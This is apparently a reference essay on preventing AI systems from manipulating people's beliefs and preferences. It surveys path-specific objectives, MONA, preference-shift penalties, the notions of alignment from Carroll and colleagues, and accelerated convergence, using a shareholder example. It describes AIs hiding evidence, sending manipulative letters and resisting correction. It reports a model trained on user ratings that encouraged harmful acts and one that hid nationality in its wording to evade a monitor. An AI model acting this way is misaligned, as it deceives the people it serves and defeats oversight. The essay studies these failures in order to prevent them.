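An ordinary agent barges and then takes the short way, for a total reward of 10. The path-specific agent calculates its rewards as if the person were still on the path. The short way is never worth taking in that calculation, so the agent takes the long way and gets 1. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt also score both agents with a penalty of 11 for barging, to represent what the designer really wants. The ordinary agent then scores −1 and the path-specific agent scores 1, even though the path-specific agent was trained without the penalty.

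If the person ends up in the river for some other reason, the path-specific agent does take the short way. The paper tests this by making the agent act at random a tenth of the time, so that it sometimes barges by accident. Its average reward rises to 1.43, while its average under the penalised score falls only to 0.9. The paper counts this flexibility as an advantage, and often it is, but the agent also has no reason to help the person out of the river. If the shareholders already believe something false about the plants, an AI trained this way gains nothing by correcting them and can keep profiting from the mistake.

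Except for effects one step ahead, nobody can measure the path-specific score by experiment, because it describes a world in which the AI has sent a letter but the shareholders think as if it hadn't. A designer has to compute the score in a simulation or make further assumptions. The most principled way is to simulate how *Z* would develop if the AI followed a policy the designer trusts. Cruder ways are to apply a rule for how *Z* usually drifts or to hold *Z* at its present value.

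### When side effects do the damage

Removing the incentive makes an AI safe only if its side effects are mostly harmless. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt call a delicate variable "stable" if actions that aren't aimed at it are unlikely to harm it. They compare it to a puzzle box, which comes apart when pressed in the right places but survives fumbling, or even use as a mallet. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, since most people manage to think for themselves while others pull them in many directions. They don't know how to prove that a variable is stable, and they expect stability to be a matter of degree.

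Their second experiment used an existing simulation of a content recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article. Users who click on an article become more likely to return, and all users grow more interested in the topics the recommender shows them. The designers treated users' preferences as delicate but let the recommender try to increase their loyalty, on the view that a service may try to win customers by serving them well. Path-specific training slowed the drift in preferences without affecting the growth of loyalty or meaningfully reducing accuracy.

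But the preferences still drifted. Even a recommender that picked articles at random changed them somewhat, and an accurate one changed them faster because it kept showing people topics they already liked. The paper also describes a worse possibility, in which the articles a user finds most interesting happen to be the ones that would radicalise them. A recommender that selects articles only for how interesting they are will then radicalise this user. If manipulation requires selecting influence for its effect on preferences, the recommender hasn't manipulated anyone, but the user ends up with the same preferences a manipulator would have produced.

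The designer also has to decide what to mark as delicate, which Farquhar, Carey and Everitt call a complicated ethical decision. If the designer marks only the shareholders' underlying concern for the climate, the weight they give to emissions can still change with their beliefs about the plants, and the AI can again gain 40 points by hiding the evidence. If the designer marks the beliefs too, the AI has no reason to inform anyone. The recommender simulation was programmed with preferences and loyalty as separate variables, but a shareholder's trust in the company's figures, beliefs about the plants and worry about grandchildren are much harder to separate.

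### Learning from people whose minds change

Path-specific training requires a score that the designer can already compute. The schemes below are for an AI that keeps learning its reward function from people, whose wishes may change because of what the AI does.

| Training scheme | Does the AI gain by changing people's beliefs? | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The AI plans for changes in its reward function | Yes, to keep the function it has | It resists correction |
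| The AI ignores future changes | No, unless people's beliefs affect its results in some other way | It plans for a future that won't happen |
| The AI tries to satisfy people's wishes directly | Yes, to make them easier to satisfy | It works well only if wishes are fixed |
| A counterfactual reward function | No | Designers must predict how beliefs would have changed |
| A fresh agent after each round of feedback | No, because its own audience never scores it | It can't learn during a task |

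The previous section explained why the first and third schemes leave the AI with an incentive to influence the shareholders. An AI that ignores future changes to its reward function judges every plan by today's function and assumes it always will, so it has no reason to keep the shareholders from revising their instructions. The drawback is that it can behave erratically. It might spend three years building a plant that only makes sense if the shareholders never change their minds, then abandon the work when they do. The incentive can also return if the shareholders have any influence beyond their instructions. For example, if they can refuse to fund the plant, their beliefs directly affect its profits, and the AI again has a reason to hide the evidence.

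A counterfactual reward function is the one the AI would have learned if it had followed some fixed, safe policy. The AI can't change that function by what it tells the shareholders, so it gains nothing by misleading them. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt point out that this is a special case of their method. But when people's beliefs change, someone has to predict what they would have come to want under the safe policy. Building a model that can predict this might require showing people the material the scheme is meant to keep from them. The designers also need to find a safe policy, which includes knowing what to ask people and how. If they already knew that, they could ask the questions without the AI.

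The last scheme separates the AI that influences people from the AI that learns from their feedback. After people talk to one agent, developers use their ratings to train a new agent from scratch. Anthropic trained an early assistant roughly this way in 2022 to collect better data. The first agent can't raise its own reward by changing people's beliefs. But the scheme also rules out designs in which an AI asks a question halfway through a task and learns from the reply.

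This approach has a weakness that a causal diagram of one agent doesn't show. Suppose the raters liked the first agent's answers partly because the answers flattered them. The reward model learns to score flattering answers highly, and the new agent is trained against it. The new agent has no incentive to influence the raters, who won't see its work until its training is over, but training still selects the kind of text that won over the first agent's raters. If manipulation means influence selected for its effect on people, the new agent may well manipulate, since that selection happened when the raters scored the first agent's answers.

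### What training on users' ratings has produced

Experiments give some idea of how strong the incentive to manipulate is when nobody removes it. In 2024, Williams and colleagues took Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that its makers had already trained to be safe, and trained it further in repeated rounds on simulated users' ratings. They used about 128,000 opening prompts in four settings: the faulty booking tool, therapy-like talks, advice about whether to try something harmful, and political questions.

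When every simulated user gave exploitable ratings, a setup the researchers call unrealistic, harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and grew more extreme. In the therapy setting, the model learned to encourage users who wanted to steal, take drugs or hurt someone. In the advice setting, it left out the drawbacks of a harmful act, because users who went ahead had a good time and rated the rest of the conversation higher. The same pattern appeared in Gemma-2 models of up to 27 billion parameters.

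Adding standard safety data did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when it made up three quarters of the training set, but it improved the model's scores on public tests for sycophancy and toxicity. When only 2% of the therapy users were exploitable, the model scored no differently from the original on those tests.

Williams and colleagues also let a trained model reason on a hidden scratchpad before it answered. The model almost always justified the harmful reply as being for the user's own good, sometimes by misreading the user's situation. An evaluator therefore can't rely on an AI's written reasons to tell whether it selected its influence for the effect on people, and what training rewarded is better evidence.

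These were simulated users and a model that is now old and weak. Training on simulated users has continued, and *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025), a paper on misalignment in language models that compete for audiences, describes a growing body of work that considers it promising. Newer evidence from real users comes from *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), which reports on a chat system in production whose developers built models to predict whether a user would give a thumbs-up or keep talking. These predictions at first agreed well with the developers' own reward model, but the developers found them unsuitable as a direct training target. Users tended to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, while saying thanks and goodbye, so the signal favoured flattery. They also skipped the button when the system asked a clarifying question, so the signal favoured long answers over clarifying questions.

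The developers kept the predictions as one of several scores for ranking candidate answers. That probably reduces the predictions' influence without removing it, because an answer that users seem likely to approve of is still more likely to be ranked first.

### Shortening the AI's horizon

A developer can remove some of the AI's stake by limiting how far ahead its rewards reach. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose what they call myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval. Ordinary reinforcement learning scores an action by its own reward plus all the rewards that follow:

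*r*ₜ + *r*ₜ₊₁ + *r*ₜ₊₂ + …

MONA drops the later rewards and adds a judgement, *A*ₜ, made at the time by an overseer who looks ahead:

*r*ₜ + *A*ₜ

The overseer estimates how much the action improves the AI's prospects. The AI can still learn long plans, but only ones whose steps look sensible to the overseer in advance.

Suppose an AI could write twelve mocking letters over a year, and an overseer would take off 1 point for each. Under the penalty score, talking the shareholders out of caring gains the AI 40 points at the end of the year. Ordinary training adds up all the points, so the letters leave the AI 28 points ahead and it learns to write them. MONA scores each letter at −1 and leaves out the 40 points, so the AI learns not to write them. But if the overseer finds the letters funny and gives each one a point, the AI will write them under MONA too.

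Farquhar, Varma and colleagues prove the general version with a causal influence diagram. A MONA agent has an instrumental control incentive on the present state, its present reward and the overseer's present approval, but not on any later state or reward. If the shareholders are the overseers, the AI has no reason to influence them in January so that they'll approve more in June, though it still has a reason to write the letter they will like best in January.

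In one of the paper's experiments, a language model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan from the rewritten text alone. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. Under ordinary training, the model learned to hide the nationality in its tone, describing the same finances more sceptically for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. The model trained with MONA didn't learn to do this, and it performed about as well as a model can without knowing the nationality.

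The approval must not depend on the outcome. In a variation, the researchers based approval on the decision that a separate, frozen copy of the model made after reading the summary. The model being trained then learned to encode nationality in the sentiment of its summaries, which brought back the hidden signal. In the shareholder example, an overseer should therefore judge a letter by reading it, not by counting the votes it produced.

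*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) reproduced another of the experiments, a toy world in which an ordinary agent blocks a camera to collect the same reward twice. It confirmed that MONA prevents this. It also introduced several approval signals learned from data, as a first step towards finding out how much the source of approval matters.

MONA has two limits that bear on manipulation. First, it doesn't stop single-step tricks, and its inventors give sycophancy as an example. In the therapy setting of Williams and colleagues, each conversation was one reply long, so there were no later rewards for MONA to remove. When that team tried conversations of up to ten steps, training became unstable and harmful behaviour didn't increase much. A shorter horizon would therefore barely reduce most of the manipulation they found. Second, MONA removes only the incentive that comes from reinforcement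 learning. A model that learned to manipulate in another way, such as by imitating people, may keep doing so.

### Teaching without caring what the learner believes

All these methods aim for an AI that has no preference about what people end up wanting. Byrnes (2026), in *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, thinks this fits our intuitions about manipulation well but would make the AI a bad teacher. Byrnes considers the most important use of advanced AI to be working out important truths, including how to keep AI safe, and explaining them to people. Explaining a surprising idea well requires noticing where the listener is confused and planning how to fix it. Byrnes wants an AI to behave like a "disagreeable nerd" who cares whether we understand. Such an AI would be optimising what people believe and, since desires depend on beliefs, what they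 want.

Byrnes is writing about hypothetical AI that works like a human brain and declines to comment on language models, but the same problem arises in the shareholders' case. Suppose the developer holds the shareholders' beliefs and preferences fixed in the score and adds a reward for accurate reports. The AI gets the same reward for one clear page on emissions as for the same figures in an appendix that nobody can follow, because both are accurate. It has no stake in whether anyone reads them, so it will produce the appendix if that is quicker.

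One commenter on the post suggests that the AI could aim for people to understand the evidence and arguments fully, without aiming for a particular conclusion. If people understood an argument and still rejected it because of a prior conviction, the AI would stop trying to persuade them. Suppose that after a clear report, 80 of 100 shareholders could explain the evidence and 50 would vote for a clean-up, while after a frightening report, 40 could explain it and 70 would vote for a clean-up. An AI aiming for votes would send the frightening report, and one aiming for understanding would send the clear one. The second AI would also have no reason to commission the tuned emissions test from the previous section, which was useful only for winning votes.

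This answers much of Byrnes's objection, because an AI can care a lot about its pupils' understanding without caring how they vote. But a developer would have trouble separating the two. "The plants emit 50 units" is a conclusion for the engineer who took the measurements and evidence for the shareholder deciding how to vote. A grader may also assume that anyone who still disagrees can't have understood, and the score would then depend on the vote again. An evaluator could check for that by finding shareholders who explain the evidence equally well but vote differently, and seeing whether the AI gets the same score for both.

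Rewarding an AI for people's understanding can give it a new stake in what they want. Shareholders who worry about the climate will study the report harder, so an AI scored on their understanding scores higher by worrying them first. The developer could remove this incentive with a path-specific objective that treats the shareholders' concern as delicate, meaning that the AI isn't rewarded for effects that run through that concern. But the AI would then lose its reason to show people why a subject matters, which good teachers often do.

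Another commenter points out that a sincere conspiracy theorist also wants listeners to understand his arguments, and can't tell that the arguments are bad. The AI's score would need a separate check that what it teaches is true and that it hasn't left out the best opposing evidence. People can check this for emissions figures, but would find it much harder for a discovery that only the AI has understood, which is the case Byrnes cares about most.

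In a different reply, a commenter proposes forbidding the AI from trying to influence beliefs except in certain narrow, often short-sighted ways. An AI helping a company write the rules for its future models could explain the considerations people ask about, but it couldn't choose its explanations for their effect on the final rules. If it foresaw a bad result, it could sometimes respond openly and without much optimisation, for example by leaving a note explaining its worry. It shouldn't quietly frame the discussion to get a different outcome. The commenter accepts that this will reduce quality somewhat, but thinks short-sighted help with the questions people ask would achieve a great deal.

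Under this rule, shareholders who ask what their plants emit would get an answer that the AI has worked hard to make clear. They wouldn't get a year of mocking letters, since nobody asked for them and their effect depends on building up over months. MONA is close to a training method for the rule and has the same gap, because a single answer that someone asked for can still flatter or mislead if that pleases whoever scores it. The commenter also worries that an AI with strong goals of its own could erode such guidelines over time.

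The rule works least well in the case that opened this reference. Shareholders who believe their plants are clean won't ask about emissions, so an AI that only answers questions will never tell them. The exception for open notes would let the AI write down the measurements and explain why they might change the shareholders' instructions. But if the note goes unread, the AI would need permission to try again, and the developer would have to specify how many times and how insistently.

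## Comparing a person's preferences with what they would have been otherwise

An AI can change what people want even when it has no incentive to. In Farquhar, Carey and Everitt's recommender simulation, users' preferences drifted even after path-specific training. A developer who objects to the drift itself can predict what a person would have wanted if the AI had followed some reference policy, measure how far the person's preferences have moved from that baseline, and lower the AI's score as the gap grows. Path-specific training also predicts what people would otherwise have wanted, but only to keep the AI from gaining by changing their preferences. This penalty applies even if the AI gained nothing from the change.

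### What the penalty does to an honest report

In its simplest form, the AI maximises

*U* − λ*D*(*w*, *b*)

*U* is the AI's score for its task, *w* is what the person wants after dealing with the AI, and *b* is the baseline. *D* measures the distance between *w* and *b*, and λ sets the penalty for each unit of distance.

In the shareholder example with the bonus score from the first section, suppose the reference policy is to do nothing. The shareholders then get no report and never see the evidence, so their baseline weight on emissions is 0. The distance is the difference between their weight on emissions and this baseline.

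| What the AI does | Weight on emissions | Score before penalty | Score after penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hides the evidence | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Reports it honestly | 1 | 110 | 110 − λ |
| Exaggerates it | 2 | 150 | 150 − 2λ |

The AI does best by exaggerating when λ is below 25 and by saying nothing when λ is above 25. An honest report beats silence only when λ is below 10 and beats exaggeration only when λ is above 40, so no value of λ makes an honest report the best option.

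If the plants were clean, the AI could also move the weight from 0 to 1 by inventing evidence, and it would receive the same penalty as for reporting real evidence. The distance depends on where the shareholders end up and not on how they got there, so it penalises learning as much as manipulation. A designer could penalise shifts towards caring about the climate less than shifts away from it, but that would build an opinion about the climate into the AI.

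### A penalty for recommender systems

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) worked out this method in detail in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, two years before the paper that introduced Bob the conspiracy theorist. A recommender system picks which posts, videos or products a person sees. A company that chooses one also influences how its users will change, even if it doesn't intend to. The researchers wanted companies to estimate those changes before deployment.

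The model represents a user's preferences at step *t* by a list of numbers, *u*ₜ, and each item by another list, *x*. Multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results gives *x*·*u*ₜ, the value the user gets from the item. At each step, the recommender shows a selection of items, the user picks one, and the user's internal state changes in a way that depends on the selection.

A company can see what it showed people and what they picked, but not what they wanted. To infer preferences from picks, the researchers assumed that a user is more likely to pick an item if they value it more or if it makes up more of the selection. They then trained a neural network to guess a user's next preferences from the user's history, and corrected it whenever its guesses, combined with this assumption, failed to predict the user's real choices. By repeating this process, the trained network could simulate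 a user's future under a recommender that nobody had deployed. Another network estimates a user's starting preferences from their history, so that a simulation can rerun the same user's past with a different recommender.

The rule of choice has to come from outside the data because, as Armstrong and Mindermann showed, the same behaviour fits many combinations of values and reasoning. The rule picks one of them. In the experiments, the network still estimated preferences fairly well when given a somewhat wrong rule, but the researchers knew the right answers because they had programmed the users.

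The researchers named two courses that a user's preferences might take, called them "safe shifts", and treated large departures from them as suspect, rather than trying to define a bad change. In the first, preferences stay as they were at the start, which the researchers considered a very crude choice. In the second, preferences develop as they would under a recommender that selects items at random. Ideally the comparison would have been with a person who could take in all the available content unaided, but nobody can collect data on such a person, so they used random selection, which at least removes the recommender's own choices.

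The distance from a safe course *v* is

*D*(*u*, *v*) = Σₜ E[*x*ₜ·*u*ₜ − *x*ₜ·*v*ₜ]

where *x*ₜ is the item the user picks under the recommender in training, *u*ₜ is what the user wants by then, and *v*ₜ is what they would want at that step on the safe course. The distance is large when people enjoy things they wouldn't otherwise have enjoyed. The recommender then maximises

Σₜ E[*x*ₜ·*u*ₜ] − ν₁*D*(*u*, *u*₀) − ν₂*D*(*u*, *n*)

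The first term is engagement, the total value users get, measured by their preferences at the time. In the penalties, *u*₀ is the starting preferences and *n* is the preferences under random selection. The coefficients ν₁ and ν₂ weight the two penalties.

If *A* is the engagement total, *B* is the value of the same items by the starting preferences, and *C* is their value by the random-selection preferences, then the objective is *A* − ν₁(*A* − *B*) − ν₂(*A* − *C*), which equals (1 − ν₁ − ν₂)*A* + ν₁*B* + ν₂*C*. Penalising the recommender is therefore the same as scoring the items by three versions of the user's preferences and taking a weighted sum. In the experiments, all three scores had equal weight, which is equivalent to setting ν₁ and ν₂ to 1/3.

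### The simulated users

Each simulated user's preferences were a direction on a circle, and most users started near 130°. The researchers designed users to choose more predictably when their preferences were near 80° and especially near 270°. A recommender gets more engagement from predictable users, so it could increase engagement by shifting users' preferences toward those directions. Users also tended to adopt preferences that would let them enjoy the content they expected to see next. The training data consisted of 7,500 simulated histories of ten steps each.

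A recommender trained for long-term engagement drove nearly everyone's preferences to one spot on the circle. A recommender that looked only one step ahead did the same to a lesser degree. Under random selection, preferences stayed more spread out but still drifted, mostly in the opposite direction. The table gives the average results when the researchers trained and scored the recommenders with full knowledge of how users change. The totals differ slightly from the sums because of rounding.

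| Recommender | By current preferences | By starting preferences | By random-selection preferences | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step ahead | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long-term | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| One step ahead, penalised | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Long-term, penalised | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

The long-term recommender pleased its users most, but what it gave them had slightly negative value by their starting preferences. With the penalty, it lost about 30% of its engagement, and users stayed much closer to the safe courses. The total rose from 6.33 to 16.05, but the penalised recommender was trained to raise that total, so the rise shows only that the training worked, not whether the new preferences were better.

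Unlike an ordinary distance, *D* can also be negative. In the table, the penalised long-term recommender's distance from the starting preferences is 5.28 − 6.21 = −0.93. This turns the penalty into a bonus, because the recommender served items that users liked less at the time than they had at the start.

A real company wouldn't know how its users change, so the researchers repeated the training and scoring with the learned model of users. The estimates still ranked penalised recommenders above unpenalised ones. For the penalised long-term recommender, the estimated total of 15.15 was close to the true total of 15.52. But for the unpenalised version, which an evaluator would most want to catch, the estimate was 7.17, more than double the true total of 3.36.

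Carroll and colleagues called this a first step in an idealised setting, and said they had set up the simulation so that manipulation would be rewarded. They expected real users' preferences to depend on beliefs about the world, not only on beliefs about what the recommender will show next. They also accepted that their list of safe shifts would lead them to penalise some harmless recommenders. Three of the four returned to the subject in the 2024 paper, which treats the method as one of several possible definitions of alignment and identifies problems with all of them.

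### What if the AI had done nothing?

An AI that talks to people has no obvious counterpart to random selection, so a designer might compare it with an AI that stays silent. Max Harms, an AI safety researcher, proposes this in *Formal Faux Corrigibility* (2024), which tries to define an AI that lets people correct it. Harms doesn't know how to distinguish good counsel from manipulation mathematically, so as a stopgap the proposal penalises the AI for both, by comparing the person's values with what they would be if the AI did nothing. Harms concedes that this penalty would discourage the AI even from talking about the history of philosophy.

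In *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, Byrnes thought that Harms had understated how bad the rule is. Plain facts can change what a person wants, so the rule seemed to penalize the AI for giving people any information.

Harms replied in the comments that the rule protects people's terminal values but lets the AI change the plans that serve them. The AI could tell someone that a store is closed, even though that would end their plan to go there. It shouldn't tell them intense stories about the suffering of pigs and so change how much they care about pigs. Even true stories could break the rule, since Harms worries about an AI that warps people's values through a series of facts. Harms would make an exception for a story that counteracts some other pressure and so keeps the person closer to how they would have been without the AI.

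When asked what makes a goal terminal, Harms divided a person's planning into a model of the world, which can be true or false, and a part that judges how desirable outcomes are. The rule protects only the part that judges outcomes.

Byrnes then added a note to the post acknowledging that the original objection might be an overstatement. Byrnes had assumed only two options, preserving whatever a person is trying to do right now or what they would want after ideal reflection, and Harms had pointed to a middle ground. The two still disagreed about how much this helps. Byrnes has promising ideas only for giving a brain-like AI simple, concrete goals, and the difference between a supervisor's terminal and instrumental goals is too abstract to qualify. Harms also thinks the rule is bad, though less bad than Byrnes does.

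Harms's version is an improvement in the shareholders' case. It penalises the AI heavily for the mocking letters but not for the honest report, which changes only the shareholders' instructions. But it doesn't penalise invented evidence either, since that also works by changing what they believe about the plants, so the rule would need a separate ban on lying. It would also penalise the AI for suggesting the visit to the flooded town if the visit gave a shareholder a new end.

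The pig stories are harder to classify than the closed store. Suppose one listener cares about every animal that can suffer but has always assumed that pigs feel very little. A true story that corrects this assumption changes their dinner plans much as the closed store changed their shopping plans. Another listener may have already known what pigs feel, and the story makes them care more. Both stop eating pork. To decide which change the AI should be penalized for, an evaluator has to know what each listener cared about before the story and at what level of generality, which many people couldn't say even about themselves.

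Byrnes raises a similar objection to penalising an AI for its overall impact on the world. Such a penalty might prevent manipulation if changing a person's goals has unusually large effects, but it could also discourage good advice, which changes what people set out to do and can have effects just as large.

### When the preferences that keep score also change

The penalty is subtracted from a task score, which also depends on someone's preferences. Carroll and colleagues give the example of Alice, who has health problems and asks her AI assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to ignore that instruction and order fast food. The assistant can satisfy either her earlier preferences or her later ones.

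Their 2024 paper extends the Markov decision process, the standard model of an agent that acts step by step. The standard model has a set of states *S*, a set of actions *A*, a rule *T* for the probability of each next state, and a reward function *R*. The dynamic-reward version adds Θ, the set of a person's possible cognitive states, with a reward function *R*_θ for each state θ. The transition rule becomes

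*T*(*s*ₜ₊₁, θₜ₊₁ | *s*ₜ, θₜ, *a*ₜ)

so that an action can change the person as well as the rest of the world.

In the standard model, the best policy is the one with the highest expected total reward. In the new model, that total depends on which cognitive state θ is used to score each step. If one policy is best according to every cognitive state the person could reach, the choice of θ doesn't matter. Otherwise, Carroll and colleagues call the situation "normatively ambiguous", and someone has to decide which states' scores count. A modeller could hide this decision by treating the person's mind as part of the world and writing a single reward function over both, but would still have to choose how much reward to give for Bob's enthusiasm after he has been converted.

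Bob's case is the simplest in which two scorers give opposite results. He gives ratings of −100 before his conversion and +100 after it. Suppose the AI has three steps and doing nothing scores 0.

| Policy | By Bob's initial preferences | By his preferences at each step | By his final preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expose him three times | −300 | −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 | 300 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |

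Bob's initial preferences favour leaving him alone, and his final ones favour turning him into a conspiracy theorist. Many readers will side with his initial preferences, but suppose he was already a conspiracy theorist when the AI first interacted with him and would gradually return to normal if it did nothing. Scoring the AI's actions by his initial preferences would then lead it to keep exposing him to conspiracy theories, and to persuade him again if he stopped believing them.

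### Eight notions of alignment

Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules for choosing the scorer. Each rule reflects an idea of what it would mean for an AI to serve someone whose preferences change.

| Notion | Preferences that score each step | Main fault |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Those the person has at that step | Rewards making people easier to please |
| Final reward | Those the person has at the end | Rewards any influence that wins approval |
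| Initial reward | Those the person had at the start | Can lock people into old wishes |
| Natural shifts reward | Those the person would have had by then if the AI had done nothing | Can't improve on the baseline, and can still push people away from it |
| Constrained real-time reward | Those at that step, but preferences must develop as they would without the AI | Often allows only inaction |
| Myopic reward | Those at that step, with the AI looking no further ahead | Misses later harm and limits what the AI can do |
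| Privileged reward | One set that the designer considers correct | Someone has to choose the set |
| ParetoUD | Every set the person could reach, each with a veto | Often allows only inaction |

A recommender trained on clicks optimizes real-time reward, since each click reflects what the user wants at that moment. Training a language model on human comparisons resembles optimizing final reward, because people judge an answer after it has affected them. A developer who learns a reward model once and then trains against it for a long time comes close to optimizing initial reward. In the paper's example, a therapy chatbot learns the preferences of a user called Charlie while he endorses unhealthy patterns of thought, and keeps encouraging those patterns even though he might have come to question them.

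For real-time reward, the paper proves that under fairly weak conditions, influencing the person yields more reward in the long run. In the simplest setting, a person has two possible reward functions and the AI can switch them permanently from one to the other. If the average reward per step after the switch exceeds the best average without it, every optimal policy makes the switch once the AI plans far enough ahead, because the loss from switching occurs once and the gain accumulates. For example, if switching loses 100 points and then adds 5 points per step, the gain offsets the loss after 20 steps.

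Planning only one step ahead removes that incentive but creates others. For example, a recommender that plans this way serves clickbait, because clickbait gets a click now and only reduces the user's trust later. Planning further ahead may prevent this. According to Carroll and colleagues, avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons.

The idea behind the 2022 penalty, which the paper calls natural shifts reward, is to score the AI by the preferences the person would have had without it. This avoids locking people into their first wishes, but it can still lead the AI to change what they want. The paper borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit about a man, also called Derek, whose great ambition is to be a poet. He never acts on it, and he would hate the life if he did. Without the AI he would keep this ambition, so the AI is scored by it and does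 best by urging him to become a poet and keeping him one. His preferences then end up far from the ones that justified urging him. Initial reward has the same result.

With privileged reward, the designer scores the AI by a chosen set of preferences, such as what the shareholders would want if they knew the facts, or what a person would want after unlimited reflection. Carroll and colleagues see nothing wrong with this where the chosen preferences lead to good behaviour, but they doubt that anyone can identify such preferences in complex settings. If the designer privileged Derek's ambition, for example, the AI would still turn him into someone who doesn't share it.

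ParetoUD is the researchers' own proposal, and the only one of the eight that guarantees no version of the person does worse than if the AI had done nothing. "UD" stands for unambiguous desirability. A policy π has this property if

EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(doing nothing) for every reachable θ

where EU_θ is the expected total reward as θ scores it. Among the policies that pass, the AI picks one that is Pareto efficient, which means that no other passing policy is better by one set of preferences and at least as good by all the rest.

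The shareholder example shows how demanding this test is. Under the penalty score, doing nothing leads to expansion, which is worth 100 to uninformed shareholders (a weight of 0) and 50 to informed ones (a weight of 1). An honest report would lead to a clean-up, worth 70 and 60 respectively. The report fails the test because it is 30 worse by uninformed preferences, even though it is 10 better by informed ones. A free filter that cut emissions from 50 to 40 would pass, since it would be worth 100 and 60. The test therefore allows uninformed preferences to rule out the evidence that would inform them. Counting only well-informed preferences would prevent this, but it would again mean choosing which preferences to privilege.

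Carroll and colleagues conclude that all eight notions either risk undesirable influence or are too cautious to be practical, and that a straightforward solution may not exist. A designer can either add value only where nobody could object, which often means doing nothing, or make contestable judgements about which influence is acceptable. The evidence consists of small constructed examples, which show that each notion can fail but not how often it would fail with real people. However, the disagreement remains even though the examples assume that the designer knows every reward function a person could have and how each action changes them. Carroll and colleagues are still cautiously optimistic, because people regularly help friends whose wishes are changing and do so acceptably without a theory.

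### A baseline can be ignorant or manipulated

Preferences formed without the AI aren't always worth preserving. In the shareholders' case, the do-nothing baseline leaves them uninformed. Suppose the designer instead uses honest reporting as the reference policy, which makes the baseline weight 1. Silence and exaggeration are then equally far from the baseline, and the bonus scores become 100 − λ for silence, 110 for an honest report and 150 − λ for exaggeration. Any λ above 40 now makes honesty the best policy, while no λ did under the do-nothing baseline. But the designer has to know in advance which report is honest, and an evaluator who knew that could check the AI's report against it directly.

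The baseline can also include the effects of someone else's manipulation. Suppose the shareholders know about the emissions and give them a weight of 1, but an industry group is about to send the mocking letters, which will lower the weight to 0 unless the AI intervenes. The baseline is then 0, so an AI that preserves the shareholders' concern by warning them is penalized for a distance of 1, while an AI that does nothing isn't penalized. Harms's exception doesn't help, because it covers only influence that brings people closer to the baseline. Using the shareholders' starting preferences as the baseline would protect the warning, but it would also penalize every change of mind they had for a good reason.

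Random selection has the same weakness. It removes the recommender's choices but not those of the people who write the material. If the industry group wrote nine of every ten articles about the company, shareholders who read a random sample would mostly get the group's view.

As people come to rely on an AI, it also gets harder to say what would have happened without it. Shareholders whose AI stopped advising them for years would probably hire another adviser, who would influence them in other ways. A designer could use a shorter period and predict, for example, what they would want next month if the AI paused until then. That is easier, but each month's baseline then includes the effects of whatever the AI did in earlier months. If the penalty grows with the square of the distance from the baseline, moving the weight from 1 to 0 in a single step incurs a penalty of λ, while twelve monthly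 steps of 1/12, each measured from a new baseline, incur a total penalty of λ/12.

The comparison is more useful as a warning than as a training penalty. Carroll and colleagues also proposed using it this way, to identify recommenders that move users far from the safe courses and examine them more closely before deployment. If shareholders advised by one AI stop caring about the climate within a year, while similar shareholders with other advisers don't, an evaluator has good reason to read what that AI sent them. The evaluator may find a sound report on how clean the plants have become, or may find the letters. A training penalty would have discouraged the report and the letters equally, without anyone reading them.

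## Testing whether the AI brings human beliefs to the same endpoint faster

A penalty on distance ignores how the shareholders' beliefs would have changed without the AI. If a newspaper was going to publish the emissions figures in two years anyway, an AI that reports them today only informs the shareholders sooner. This suggests another criterion, accelerated convergence, under which an AI's influence counts as learning if it brings people sooner to beliefs they would have reached without it. Much good teaching fits this description. A coach can tell a chess pupil in her first lesson to castle early, which she might otherwise work out over hundreds of lost games.

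The criterion allows an AI to change people's beliefs a great deal, provided they would eventually have reached the same beliefs without it. It also covers instrumental preferences, since these depend on beliefs. Whether it works for terminal preferences depends on whether those also have an endpoint.

### The same limit and a smaller distance

Let *b*ₜ be the probability a person would give to some claim at time *t* without the AI, and *a*ₜ the probability they give it with the AI. Suppose *b*ₜ settles towards a limit, *L*. The AI's influence passes the test if:

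1. *a*ₜ also settles towards *L*, and
2. |*a*ₜ − *L*| ≤ |*b*ₜ − *L*| at every time *t*, and the gap is strictly smaller at some times.

The first condition rules out an AI that brings people's beliefs to a different endpoint. The second is needed to rule out detours and delays on the way there. Without it, an AI could mislead people for ten years and still pass by telling them the truth in the eleventh.

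The shareholders initially give a 0.3 probability that emissions are high, or odds of 3 to 7. Suppose emissions really are high and each independent report doubles the odds, so that after *n* reports the odds are (3 × 2ⁿ) to 7.

| Reports | Odds | Probability | Time at one report a year | Time at ten a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 to 7 | 30% | – | – |
| 1 | 6 to 7 | 46% | 1 year | About 1 month |
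| 3 | 24 to 7 | 77% | 3 years | About 4 months |
| 5 | 96 to 7 | 93% | 5 years | 6 months |
| 6 | 192 to 7 | 96% | 6 years | About 7 months |

Without the AI, the shareholders get one report a year and take six years to become more than 95% certain. If the AI finds them ten reports a year, they take about seven months. They approach certainty in both cases, but they are always closer to it with the AI, so the AI passes the test.

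Real reports sometimes support the wrong conclusion. Suppose each report comes from a test that reads "high" two times in three at a dirty plant and one time in three at a clean plant. A high reading then doubles the odds that the plant is dirty and a low reading halves them, so the shareholders of a dirty plant would typically need about 18 readings, 12 high and 6 low, to pass 95%. Each low reading temporarily moves them away from the truth, even though the AI is right to pass it on. An evaluator therefore has to apply the second condition to the average distance over many runs, or an honest AI would fail because of an unlucky reading.

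### Passing on only the favourable reports

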